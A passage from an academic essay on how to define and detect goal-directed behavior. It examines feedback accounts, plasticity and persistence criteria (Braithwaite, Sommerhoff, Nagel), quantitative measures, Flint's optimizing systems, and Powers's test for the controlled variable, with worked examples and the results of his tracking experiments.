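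The third premise is hard to deny, and it has a longer history than cybernetics. In *Intentional Inexistence*, Roderick Chisholm discusses Franz Brentano's nineteenth-century thesis that psychological phenomena have a "direction upon an object", and that the object need not be real. A person can hope for, fear or look for something that does not exist. Brentano thought that only mental phenomena have this feature. Ordinary physical relations require real objects, so a torpedo can't collide with a ship that isn't there. If Brentano was right, the missing key is an example of the feature that distinguishes purposes from physical processes, and no arrangement of signals could reproduce that feature.

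The weak point is the first premise, that feedback requires signals from the goal. This describes a torpedo following a noisy ship well, but it doesn't fit a device as familiar as a thermostat. When the room is at 12 degrees and the dial is set to 20, the thermometer measures the present temperature. The thermostat gets no signal from a room at 20 degrees, because there is no such room yet. If the furnace is broken, the thermostat goes on calling for heat all winter even though the house never reaches the target temperature, much as a person can search the house for a key that isn't there.

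The defender can therefore say that the target is inside the system. Von Glasersfeld, drawing on the control theorist William Powers, holds that a feedback device compares what it senses with an internal reference, so its goal is neither outside it nor in the future. In his example, a prisoner planning to escape pictures life outside, using things he has known or dreamed of, and acts to make his situation match that picture. Likewise, the man looking for his key compares what he sees in each drawer with what he remembers of the key, and opens another drawer when they do not match. He can make this comparison using light from the drawers, without receiving anything from the key.

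This lets us still call the man's search purposive, but the search no longer much resembles the loop that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described. In the heating system, the size and sign of the error determined the next correction. The man finds no key in each drawer he opens, and that result doesn't show him where to look next. The tenth drawer leaves him no nearer to the key than the first. Counting the places he has left to search as the error would not solve the problem, because the count would reach zero with the key still in the river. Besides a comparison with a target, a search needs some record of where one has already looked and a way of choosing where to look next.

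The reply also creates a problem for the method, because if the goal is an internal representation, a criterion limited to inputs and outputs seems unable to establish what the goal is. For example, a man opening drawers may be looking for a key, a passport or a pair of glasses, and if he finds nothing, his movements could be the same in all three cases.

Part of that difficulty can be avoided. An experimenter could put a key in one drawer, a passport in another and glasses in a third, and see which of them ends the man's search. We could then infer what he would have accepted, even though no key was there on the day in question. Similarly, a torpedo circling in an empty sea is looking for a ship, or at least for a ship's noise, if it would have turned and followed had there been one. On this approach, the goal is whatever would have ended or redirected the behavior, and an observer can identify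 it without examining the internal mechanism.

The feedback analysis has difficulty with impossible goals. For centuries people tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a straightedge and compasses. In 1882 the mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. We can't ask what one of these people would have done on finding a correct construction, because no possible situation contains one. We can ask what he would have accepted, but he could only have accepted a construction with a mistake he failed to notice, and he was not looking for that. His goal seems to depend on what he understood by a square and a circle, and a list of what would have satisfied him does not capture that understanding.

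A defender of the feedback analysis must now appeal to representation and explain it. One might say that the dial's position represents 20 degrees because the thermostat steers the room to 20 degrees. But this explanation is circular if the representation is also what makes the steering aim at 20. Someone who appeals to internal targets therefore needs an independent account of what makes a state inside a system stand for a state outside it. The circularity may be harmless for a simple thermostat, because a description of the mechanism leaves little more to explain, but it is most of the problem in the case of the man trying to square the circle.

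### Jonas: carrying out a purpose and having one

Even if a defender of the feedback analysis can explain the target, the target may not belong to the device. In the machines that von Glasersfeld considers, from the refrigerator's thermostat to the automatic pilot, the user always sets the target. The philosopher Hans Jonas developed this objection in a 1953 critique of cybernetics, arguing that a feedback device carries out a purpose without having one. A torpedo carries out the purpose of the people who fired it, and it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits.

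Jonas traced the difference to need. An animal must keep taking in food and air to go on existing, so its activity matters to it. A machine such as a thermostat exists equally well whether it is running or switched off. Cybernetics had connected sensing with movement, but Jonas thought it left out the wanting that links the two in an animal. A mouse goes to cheese because it is hungry, and nothing in a torpedo corresponds to hunger.

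Nahas, building on mid-twentieth-century critics of cybernetics, distinguishes two kinds of purpose. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which comes from its maker or user. An organism has an intrinsic purpose because its own activity is directed toward its growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas argues that the cybernetic account blurred this distinction, and that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. On this view, the thermostat's setting counts as a goal only because somebody wants the room warm.

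Whether Jonas's objection refutes the feedback criterion depends on what the criterion is for. Jonas gave no example of a device that steers by its errors without steering toward anything, and he could accept every fact about the torpedo's path, including how it would respond to a noisemaker. His objection therefore doesn't refute the criterion as a test of whether behavior is directed at an end. It does refute the criterion as a definition of what it is for something to have an end of its own, unless one denies any difference between carrying out a purpose and having one. Rosenblueth and Wiener came close to denying this difference, since they wanted one concept of purpose for animals and machines.

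Jonas's proposal also has difficulties as a test. Much purposeful behavior has little to do with staying alive. People do crosswords, and soldiers sometimes give up their lives on purpose. If having something at stake means caring how things turn out, the proposal can account for crosswords, but it is then close to Taylor's view and raises the same question of how observers can tell whether something cares. If it means that a thing will cease to exist unless its activity continues, observers can check for it, but Perry's candle flame then qualifies, because it exists only as long as it burns.

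The two ideas can be combined: a thing has a purpose of its own if it steers by its errors and its continued existence depends on that steering. This test would exclude both the flame and the ordinary thermostat. Bedau also looks beyond the mechanism, and proposes to explain what is wrong with the pendulum in terms of value. But the combined test would admit some machines. Suppose a robot keeps its control program in a memory that goes blank when the battery dies, and it steers itself to a charger whenever the charge runs low. It has to keep running to remain the system it is, and it acts accordingly. Anyone who still denies that the robot has a purpose must be relying on something other than need in this observable sense, perhaps feeling, which the 1943 criterion never tested for.

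## Reaching the same end under varied conditions

The 1943 analysis tied purpose to one kind of control, in which an error guides the next movement. Other writers held that behavior aims at an outcome if it would still have led there from a different starting point or in different surroundings, whatever the mechanism. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, divides this idea into plasticity and persistence. A system shows plasticity when it reaches the outcome from various starting positions or by various routes, and persistence when it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A hunting falcon shows both, because it heads for prey from any part of a field and changes course when the prey runs.

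### Braithwaite and Sommerhoff

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave plasticity an exact form in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Let *e* be the state of a system at the start, and let *f* be the outside conditions that will affect it, which he called field-conditions. Together they determine a causal chain, *c*(*e*, *f*). For a given outcome Γ, the "variancy" φ is the set of all field-conditions under which the chain ends in Γ:

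φ = {*f* : *c*(*e*, *f*) ends in Γ}.

Behavior is plastic toward Γ if φ has more than one member, and the wider the range of conditions in φ, the more plastic the behavior. Of the two torpedoes fired at an anchored ship, the unguided one hits only if the ship stays where it is. For the homing torpedo, φ also includes conditions in which the ship turns left, turns right or speeds up.

Some variations in conditions are too trivial to count. An arrow can hit its target on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, but this does not show that the arrow has a goal. Braithwaite had in mind a system that reaches the same end by different forms of activity, so the conditions in φ must affect the route.

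His definition does not cover how the behavior comes to suit the conditions. Gerd Sommerhoff had already dealt with that in *Analytical Biology* (1950), with a relation he called directive correlation. Suppose that some circumstance *C* can take a range of values at an early time. A little later it has affected both the system's response, *R*, and the state of the surroundings, *E*. Later still, the outcome *G* either happens or doesn't. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to *G*, if two things hold for any different values *c* and *c*′ in the range:

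*R*(*c*) with *E*(*c*) produces *G*;
*R*(*c*) with *E*(*c*′) does not.

Behavior passes this test when one earlier cause changes both the response and the surroundings, each response suits the surroundings it comes with, and a mismatched pair would fail. When the ship turns, the turn changes where the ship will be and, through the sound reaching the torpedo, the angle of the torpedo's rudder. A torpedo with its rudder angled to hit a ship turning left would miss if the ship had turned right. The rock in the pipe fails the test because its size would have been the same in a wider pipe.

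Under Perry's 1917 rule, too, the response varies with the environment while the result stays constant. Sommerhoff added that the response and the environmental condition must share a cause, and that mismatched pairs of the two must fail to produce the result. Together, these requirements rule out a lucky fit. They don't yet rule out a marble rolling in a bowl, because the slope pushes it toward the center from either side.

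### Nagel's conditions, with numbers

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel took up Sommerhoff's approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures in 1977. He analyzed a system into parts whose states together determine whether it is in the goal state *G*. With three variables, *A*, *B* and *C*, his conditions come to this:

1. Within certain limits, any value of one variable can occur together with any values of the others.
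2. The system is in *G* at (*a*₀, *b*₀, *c*₀), but a change in *A* to *a*₁ would take it out of *G* if *B* and *C* stayed as they were.
3. When *A* changes to *a*₁, *B* or *C* or both change in such a way that the system stays in *G* or returns to it. This holds for a whole range of values of *a*₁.

Body temperature shows how the conditions work. Suppose the body produces *M* watts of heat and loses *h* watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air. It settles at the temperature where production equals loss:

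body temperature = air temperature + *M*/*h*.

The body regulates its temperature by shivering, which raises *M*, and by narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, which lowers *h*. The figures below are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Air (°C) | *M* | *h* | Body settles at (°C) | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 100 | 10 | 37 | Nothing yet |
| 17 | 100 | 10 | 27 | The air cools and nothing compensates |
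| 17 | 100 | 5 | 37 | The vessels narrow |
| 17 | 200 | 10 | 37 | The person shivers |
| 17 | 120 | 6 | 37 | Some of each |

The second row meets Nagel's second condition, since the cold air alone would take the body out of its goal state. The last three rows show ways of meeting the third condition. If the vessels can lower *h* only to 5, they can keep the body in its goal state only down to an air temperature of 17 degrees. If shivering can also raise *M* to 300, the body can stay in that state down to −23 degrees.

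The first condition is the one that matters for the marble. No law of physics links cold air to shivering. A body at 17 degrees could produce 100 watts of heat or 200, with its blood vessels wide or narrow, and a body whose nerves had stopped working might show any combination. In a healthy body, the right values occur together because nerves and glands connect them.

Nagel concluded that a pendulum, by contrast, is not goal-directed, because its variables are not independent. Given gravity and the string, the angle of the bob determines the force pulling it back, so the two cannot be set separately. A marble in a bowl fails for the same reason, since its position determines the push it gets from the slope. Nagel needed an exclusion like this because, as he admitted, plasticity and persistence would otherwise apply to "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium.

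### More pendulums

Bedau tests the independence condition by building pendulums that satisfy it. The first hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the local temperature. Gravity and temperature both affect its motion, and neither determines the other. The pendulum therefore has two independent variables, but it has no more of a goal than a pendulum on a string.

Nagel's defender can reply that temperature does nothing to bring the bob back, and require two independent *restoring* forces. Bedau then gives the pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back. The defender might require the two forces to work together, but this would exclude one of Nagel's own examples, the regulation of water in the blood. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each in response to the water level, and according to Bedau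 they are no more coordinated with each other than gravity is with the magnet.

The condition can also be read as requiring the disturbance to be independent of the response. This reading excludes all the pendulums, but it also seems to exclude working regulators, since a good regulator makes the response match the disturbance. Andrew Woodfield raised this difficulty with Nagel, who answered in 1977 that the variables must be independent except for the match that the system itself produces. His example was the governor of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can be at any spread while the engine runs at any speed, so the two correspond only because of the linkage.

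Bedau responds by imagining the bowl shattered. Without the bowl's sides, the marble's position no longer determines a push toward the center, so here too the match depended on a structure as well as the laws of nature.

The cases still differ, because the link between the governor and the engine is a separate part that can be disconnected, leaving both in working order. The bowl has no such link, since the same glass holds the marble up and pushes it back. But Nagel's condition concerns which values can occur together, not whether parts can be separated, so someone who wants to exclude the marble on this ground has to add a rule for dividing a system into parts.

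Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, points out another weakness. Nagel required that no *known* law of nature connect the variables, and he accepted that this made the verdict relative to the science of the day. Taken literally, the requirement implies that the pendulum was goal-directed until somebody worked out how its angle determines the restoring force. In 1961 Nagel had noted that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were seeking their natural places, and he called it an open question whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. Dropping the word "known" removes this dependence on current science, but leaves open which features of the bowl belong to the system and which to the fixed background.

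A last proposal requires the connection between disturbance and response to be complex and indirect. Bedau replies with a pendulum that has a rubber band, a balloon and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with the band's length depending on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. But the bob's position at any moment still directly determines the pull on it, so most of the complexity is outside the connection between disturbance and response. A fairer test would be a pendulum with a sensor that reads the bob's angle and a motor that pushes it back. It is much less obvious that this device has no goal, and a false reading could send the bob to the wrong place, just as a warm cup can make a thermostat misread the temperature of a room.

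Bedau denies that human interest decides which equilibrium is a goal, because undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody, and wanting a marble to return to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal. He thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return benefits nothing. By "benefit" he means something that is good for a creature whatever anyone else thinks of it, as water is good for a plant. If a creature's organ of balance were a small marble in a bowl, the marble would move exactly as it does in an ordinary bowl, but its return to the center would help the creature stay upright. Bedau holds that the organ would then be part of a goal-directed system.

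The example may show less than he wants. *Teleology*, a 2024 book by Tugby, distinguishes having a function from having a goal. Coat pegs and fridge magnets have functions in people's activities but are too simple to direct themselves at anything. Likewise, the marble in the creature's head has acquired a function, but the goal of staying upright belongs to the creature. The example leaves open the original question of what makes the creature itself goal-directed, and not just a larger equilibrium that happens to benefit it.

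### The cat at the mousehole

A criterion that excluded the marble would still have to identify the goals of the systems it included. Israel Scheffler argued in 1959 that plasticity can't do this, and he repeated the argument in a 1963 book, which is the version Tugby sets out. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. Braithwaite inferred φ from past successes, but this chain of events does not end in a catch. As with the missing key, the obvious remedy is to say that if a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it.

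The cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared. Some field-conditions lead from its present crouch to a mouse and others lead to cream, so the crouching is plastic toward both, even though the cat is waiting for a mouse. Counting the conditions in each set won't identify the mouse as the goal, since a pampered cat may live in a house where cream turns up far more often than mice.

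Outcomes that always occur together cause a similar problem. Whenever a torpedo hits the ship, it also makes a loud bang. The two outcomes have the same variancy, so changing the torpedo's starting point can't show which one is the goal.

One possible solution is to vary what might be keeping the cat there. The cat will probably leave if we plug the hole, but it will stay if we remove the cream from the refrigerator. This is good evidence that the cat wants a mouse, but it concerns what the crouching depends on, not the range of conditions under which the cat gets something. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add requirements about how behavior begins and ends. These might help if the cat drank the cream and then went back to the hole, but not if it then went to sleep.

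Critics also found cases in which the goal is real but the relevant "would have" statement is false. Suppose the cat's owner would offer the cat salmon, which it prefers, whenever a mouse appeared. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, though catching it was the goal until that moment. Lowell Nissen described a man who means to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that tries to kill but regularly misses and only wounds, so that its actual and hypothetical results all suggest that its goal is to wound.

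Woodfield considered adding that the behavior would have succeeded if no obstacle had been present. But obstacles are hard to define. A complete list of them would be endless. If an obstacle is anything that prevents success, the condition becomes "it would succeed unless something stopped it", which is true of everything.

Tugby notes that philosophers had the same trouble defining properties such as fragility. A foam dish is not fragile, even if it would break when struck because the noise would drive someone nearby to tear it apart. Tugby suggests that having a goal may be a real property of a complex system, distinct from the truth of the "would have" statements it makes true. Purpose would then not depend on the observer, but an experimenter would still have to detect it through the same trials. A more practical response is to measure how often the system succeeds across many cases,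 rather than require success in every one. An exception such as the salmon case then matters little, provided that it does not arise every time.

### Fields and measurements

The biologist Daniel McShea proposes that goal-directed systems share a structure, though he doesn't offer it as a definition. In each system, a smaller thing moves inside a larger field that directs it. The field may be a chemical gradient around a bacterium, the sound around a torpedo, or the wall that someone feels along for a light switch in a dark room. The field can direct the thing back wherever it starts and wherever a disturbance pushes it, which accounts for both plasticity and persistence. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) applies the theory to dung beetles, which are directed by polarized light from the sky even though the sky has no intentions.

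The light switch sends out no signal, which shows that a directing field doesn't have to come from the goal. A field could therefore also direct the man searching his house for a key that is in the river. But gravity and the shape of a bowl direct a marble in much the same way, so a directing field can't distinguish the mouse from the marble.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned persistence and plasticity into numbers. Persistence measures how much more often something moves toward the goal than it would by chance. If *G* of its *N* moves are toward the goal, and a randomly moving thing would make a fraction *R* of its moves that way, then

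*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

Suppose 70 of 100 moves are toward the goal, when 50 would be expected by chance. Then *P* = (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 means every move is toward the goal. Correcting for chance matters near walls, where a bacterium may move toward the middle of a dish because the wall blocks other directions.

They measure plasticity by how much longer the path to the goal becomes as the starting point moves farther away. They plot path length against starting distance, fit a line with slope *S*, and set *Q* = 1/*S*. Something that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. They chose this measure because, in the one- and two-dimensional spaces they considered, even a random walker eventually reaches the goal from any starting point, so reaching it would not distinguish a random walker from a torpedo.

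The first demonstration applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel with an attractive chemical at one end. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, so about 52 of every 100 moves went the right way. In the second, a person searched 40 times for a hidden heat source by sliding a finger along a grid on a metal plate. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at all but the longest distances, and was higher where the person could feel the warmth. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of starting distance added between five and six steps.

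Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that it has at least two partly separate components, because the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity while the person did the reverse. The first conclusion is reasonable. The second rests on comparing two very different experiments, a comparison they say is not meaningful. Their thought experiment supports the second conclusion better. In it, one person zigzags constantly toward a goal, gaining a little with most moves but taking a very long path, while another mostly makes tiny random movements and occasionally goes straight for the goal.

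The bacterial figures also show that plasticity depends on a finish line that the researchers had to choose. With an arbitrary line 300 units from the rich end of the channel, plasticity was 0.714, and with a line at 100 units it was 0.502. Presumably no bacterium was trying to reach either line. The formula gives a respectable score for a goal that the experimenter made up, which is a numerical example of Scheffler's problem.

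The measures also cannot exclude the marble. In a bowl of thick oil, it would move slowly straight to the bottom from any starting point and score 1 on both measures, well above the human being. Lee and McShea do not claim otherwise. They offer the measures for systems that people already agree have goals, and they set no minimum score for a system to count as having a goal.

### Accepting the marble

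Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, takes the option that Nagel rejected and uses a definition that includes the marble. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any configuration in a broad set *B*, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set *T*, the target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way. One example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, the program still arrives at the right answer. Another example is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day.

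A ball in a valley also fits Flint's definition. Nagel feared that a concept broad enough to include such things would distinguish nothing, but Flint's definition excludes many systems. It excludes colliding billiard balls, because moving one changes where they all end up, and a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not tend to bring spilled water back, so *B* is no larger than *T*. The rock in the pipe fails for the same reason, because nothing returns it once someone has pulled it out.

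Flint then ranks the systems that pass by how robust they are and how easily someone can give them a new target. A ball with a robot programmed to move it to the bottom of the valley is more robust than a ball alone, because the robot can lift it over a barrier. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the ball somewhere else, whereas moving the lowest point of a valley requires reshaping the ground. A tree is in between, since giving its leaves a new shape would mean altering the DNA in all its cells.

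This second measure, which Flint calls retargetability, separates the robot from the marble better than Nagel's independence condition does. The division is imperfect because Flint requires the change to be microscopic. This requirement excludes a compass needle, which needs a magnet beside it to point elsewhere, but it may also exclude an old thermostat with a dial that moves a metal part.

The definition also needs a time limit. Eventually the sealed chamber runs out of power, and the builders and the house decay into a uniform gas. Flint concedes that in this sense there are no optimizing systems, and proposes either assuming an outside source of power or testing a system only up to a stated time. Either choice is part of the frame and, once made, doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

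Choosing the target is harder. The builders' chamber ends up with both a finished house and an empty woodpile. Flint can treat the whole final configuration as the target, but this doesn't show which of the two the builders were after. Interfering with each separately would show it. The builders would replace a missing wall, but if someone put spare timber on the pile after the house was finished, they would probably leave it there.

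## Finding the goal by disturbing the system

The control theorist William Powers developed a general method for finding out what a system is trying to do by interfering with it, in the same way that interference would reveal the builders' goal. The method is part of perceptual control theory, his version of the feedback analysis.

### What a feedback system controls

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed the disappointing record of cybernetics in psychology partly on a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book. The diagram shows the reference value as an arrow labeled "input" entering the part that computes the error, and psychologists mistook it for a stimulus reaching the senses. Engineers draw this value as coming from outside because a user sets it on a machine's dial. Animals have no such dial, so Powers placed their reference values inside the nervous system, as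 signals that other processes there produce. He called such a signal a purpose.

Powers also argued that feedback systems control their perceptions rather than their output. A thermostat's output varies, since it runs the furnace for hours on a cold day and hardly at all on a mild one, but its thermometer reading stays about the same. That reading is the thermostat's perception, a word that here implies no awareness.

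Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes the loop with two equations that hold at the same time. In simplified form, with *r* for the reference value, *p* for the perception, *o* for the output, *d* for the disturbance and *G* for the strength of the response, they are

*o* = *G*(*r* − *p*)
*p* = *o* + *d*.

Solving them gives

*p* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)
*o* = *G*(*r* − *d*)/(1 + *G*).

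When *G* is large, the perception stays close to *r*, and the output takes whatever value cancels the disturbance. For example, if *r* = 0 and *G* = 30, a disturbance of 31 units produces an output of −30 and moves the perception by only 1. A response this strong would make the stepwise heating system of 1943 overshoot wildly, but a system with the same *G* is stable if its output builds up gradually.

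On this view, a torpedo that steers by sound controls the direction from which it hears the loudest noise. When it chases a noisemaker, it therefore achieves its own goal, even though it fails to achieve the navy's.

Saying that people control only their perceptions seems less natural, because a navigator wants the ship to be on course, not to see a certain compass reading. But Powers pointed out that a navigator who remembers that the compass is a few degrees off will compensate by holding the needle away from the intended course. In his theory, a higher control system sets the reference value for a lower one, so the navigator adjusts the target for the needle to control something else, such as the ship's position on the chart. But that position is also a perception, so the theory can represent the wish that the ship really be there only through the further checks the navigator would make.

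### Goals that the system never reaches

A reference signal exists whether or not the perception ever matches it, which is why von Glasersfeld could use Powers's theory to answer the problem of the missing key. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (2013) describes a thermostat's setting as a present representation of a future state.

Powers also had a way of measuring a reference value that works even if the system never reaches that value by itself. The experimenter supplies the result from outside and notes when the system stops working to produce it. For example, if a rat must press a lever 10 times for each food pellet and keeps its supply at 3 pellets a minute, it will press 30 times a minute. If the experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute, the theory predicts 20 presses a minute, and with 3 free pellets, none. Similarly, one can find the setting of a thermostat with a broken furnace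 by warming its sensor until it stops calling for heat. The method doesn't work for impossible goals such as squaring the circle.

### The test for the controlled variable

In an article for owners of home computers, Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, set out a nine-step test for what a system is controlling. The steps come down to these:

1. Propose a variable that the system may be controlling.
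2. Work out how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply disturbances of various sizes and directions, and measure how far the variable moves.
4. If it moves about as far as predicted, reject it and propose another.
5. If it moves much less, find out what is opposing the disturbance, and check that the opposition varies so as to cancel it.
6. Find out how the system senses the variable, and block the sensor. If control continues, that was the wrong sensor. If no sensor turns up, the test has not shown that there is a control system.

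In Powers's example, someone pushes a life-size statue and it barely tilts. An iron rod bracing its back would explain that, but suppose the cause is a set of motors, wired to a black box, that tilt the base just enough to offset each push. The experimenter guesses that the box senses the statue's angle through a nearby photocell, but covering the photocell only turns on the floodlights, and the statue resists as before. Disconnecting four strain gauges in the base does let the statue tilt, so those are the sensors. Finding them corrects the experimenter's idea of the goal, because it shows that the box was controlling where the statue's weight pressed on the base, which changes with the angle but is a different variable.

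That step can go beyond the 1943 method, which was limited to inputs and outputs. Covering a photocell stays within the method because it only changes an input, but tracing wires to a black box means examining the system's internal structure.

### The tracking experiments

The 1978 paper reports six experiments on people. A practiced subject sat at a screen and held a stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down the screen. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position to the sum of the stick's position and a smoothly changing random disturbance. The subject could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. A run usually lasted a minute.

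Powers first asked subjects to hold the cursor level with the center of the screen. The cursor typically strayed by about 2% of the full scale, while the hand traced a mirror image of the disturbance. Subjects did as well when he let them choose another position, which shows that the subject, not the apparatus, set the target.

He then asked the subject to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. The hand moved in the same rhythm until the disturbance began. After that, the cursor kept the rhythm but the hand moved irregularly, so a record of the hand alone would not have shown what the subject was doing.

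In the fourth experiment, the stick moved the cursor three times as far for the same movement at the edges of the screen as at the center. Most subjects noticed nothing, and the cursor's error stayed at about 2%. But the graph of hand position against disturbance changed shape to match the new linkage, so a psychologist who read it as a law of human response would have been describing the apparatus.

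Powers applied the test in the fifth experiment. The screen now showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance, and moving the stick sent two of them up and the other two down. The subject chose one to hold steady. Powers calculated how much each cursor would vary if the hand were not opposing its disturbance, and compared this with how much it actually varied. The chosen cursor varied far less than expected. Covering it with a strip of cardboard destroyed control, while covering the others made no difference.

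Finally, Powers asked subjects to hold constant something other than the position of one cursor. This baffled most of them at first, but they learned to keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line. He counted 16 such possibilities on the display. The stick moved in only one dimension, so a subject could control only one at a time.

The subjects were following instructions, at least in outline, so the experiments show that the test can recover a purpose that is already largely known, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

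### Why the hand and the cursor are almost uncorrelated

The disturbance could reach the subject only through the cursor, so one would expect the cursor to correlate closely with the hand, but it did not. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2013) got the same pattern from a simulated controller. The table omits plus and minus signs.

| Correlation between | Powers's subjects | Kennaway's simulation |
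|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and output (the hand) | Above 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Controlled variable (the cursor) and output | Below 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Controlled variable and disturbance | Below 0.1 | 0.043 |

The explanation is that the cursor's error determines how fast the hand moves, not where it is. Let *c* be the cursor's distance from its target, *h* the hand's position and *d* the disturbance. Then

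*c* = *h* + *d*
rate of change of *h* = −*kc*.

If control is good, *c* stays near zero, so *h* nearly equals −*d*. This is why the correlation between hand and disturbance is very high.

At the end of a swing, the hand is momentarily still, so the cursor is on target even though the hand is far from the middle. The error is largest when the hand is moving fastest, which may be as it passes through the middle. The errors have opposite signs when the hand moves in opposite directions, so they cancel. The product of *h* and its rate of change is the rate of change of *h*²/2. This product averages zero over any period in which the hand ends where it began, so the correlation between the hand's position and the cursor's error is also zero.

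Powers noted that a standard analysis would discard the cursor as irrelevant, although it was the only thing the subject was responding to. He concluded that the basis of experimental psychology breaks down. His results support the narrower conclusion that correlations can be badly misleading wherever a control system is at work. How much of psychology this affects depends on how much behavior is control of this kind, and six tracking tasks can't establish that.

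### Two goals that produce the same movements

People are poor at seeing what someone else is controlling. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together. The person on the right moved his pen. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot, and viewers had to guess this instruction. None of 102 visitors to a university open day guessed correctly, and only 26 of 203 people did online. Many thought the person on the left was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped, with 5 of 40 guessing correctly, compared with 4 of 39 who had watched the pen. Rosenblueth and Wiener relied on an onlooker to recognize that a car was after a man, but onlookers evidently don't always recognize what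 someone is trying to do.

Willett and colleagues also built a computer model designed only to hold the knot in one place. Its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. The typical error fell from 7% to 3% of the pen's range when the model's target was slightly to one side of the dot. They inferred that the person was looking at the board from an angle and keeping the knot where it *appeared* to cover the dot. This supports Powers's claim that people control perceptions, though predicting the offset in advance from the position of the person's eyes would have been stronger evidence.

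The good fit does not rule out one of the viewers' wrong answers, that the person on the left was doing the opposite of the person on the right, because keeping the knot over the dot requires that movement. To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter could tie a thread to the knot and pull it.

Suppose all positions lie along one line and we measure them from the dot. In the model, the knot's position is the sum of the two pens' positions. Let the thread add 4 units.

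| Right pen | Thread | If the goal is the knot: left pen, knot | If the goal is to mirror: left pen, knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −6, 0 | −6, 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 6 | 4 | −10, 0 | −6, 4 |

Even many recordings made without the thread cannot distinguish the two goals. If nobody opposed it, the thread would move the knot 4 units. Someone controlling the knot cancels that effect, while someone mirroring the other pen lets it happen. Hiding the right-hand pen is a further check, because it would stop someone from mirroring that pen but would not affect someone watching the knot.

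### Limits of the test

The test can reject a candidate variable, but the experimenter has to think of the candidates. If the experimenter never tries the right one, a closely related one may pass, as the statue's angle nearly did. Powers thought that even three cursors on a screen offered an unlimited number of variables to control, counting patterns of movement over time. So a variable that passes has only done better than the others tested. The person at the whiteboard was also controlling more than one thing. Pulling on the knot reveals that he was keeping it over the dot, but not that he did so to follow instructions.

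Scheffler's problem of multiple goals returns when variables always change together. Yin and colleagues trained six hungry rats to press a lever for food, then raised the average number of presses required per pellet from 5 to 10 and then 20. The rats pressed faster, and the rate at which they got pellets stayed roughly constant. Yin concluded that they were controlling the rate of reward. But each pellet weighed 45 milligrams, so the number of pellets per minute, the weight of food and presumably the calories all rose and fell together. Using pellets of different sizes and richness could separate these variables. But no disturbance can change a circle's radius without changing its area, so a system that holds one constant also holds the other constant.

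A system can also fail the test and still have a goal. Kennaway notes that the disturbance must have a size and speed the system can handle. Yin remarks that in a hurricane, a pigeon may move much like a rock of the same mass. The thermostat with the broken furnace also fails the test, because it can't oppose the cold.

The marble in the bowl is the opposite problem, because it passes the first five steps. A push moves it much less than it would on a flat table, and the slope pushes back harder the farther it goes. Kennaway points out that the marble stays displaced as long as the push lasts, while his simulated controller brings its variable all the way back. This difference does not separate marbles from controllers in general, because a steady disturbance also leaves a small steady error in the simplified loop that Marken describes.

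Yin adds that a pendulum resists weakly and that the energy for its return comes from the disturbance, whereas an animal's energy comes from food. The source of energy is a better sign of purpose than the strength of resistance, since a nail holds a board more firmly than any person could. Using it also revives the 1943 distinction between active and passive behavior.

The sensing step excludes the marble and the nail more directly, because neither has a sensor to block. The experimenter must block or falsify the signal without disabling the means of action, a condition that Powers did not state. Without it, someone could argue that the bowl senses the marble through contact with the glass, since removing the glass ends the resistance. Removing the glass fails the condition because it also removes the thing that pushes back. Covering the cursor meets it because the subject's arm can still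 move, and holding a warm cup against a thermostat's sensor meets it because the furnace still works.

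## Behavior that occurs because of its effects

Blocking a sensor shows which variable a system responds to, but not whether the effects of the system's actions influence its behavior. Perry thought in 1917 that purpose in the full sense depended on this influence. The philosophers Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who attacked the 1943 paper) and Larry Wright later built definitions around the same idea.

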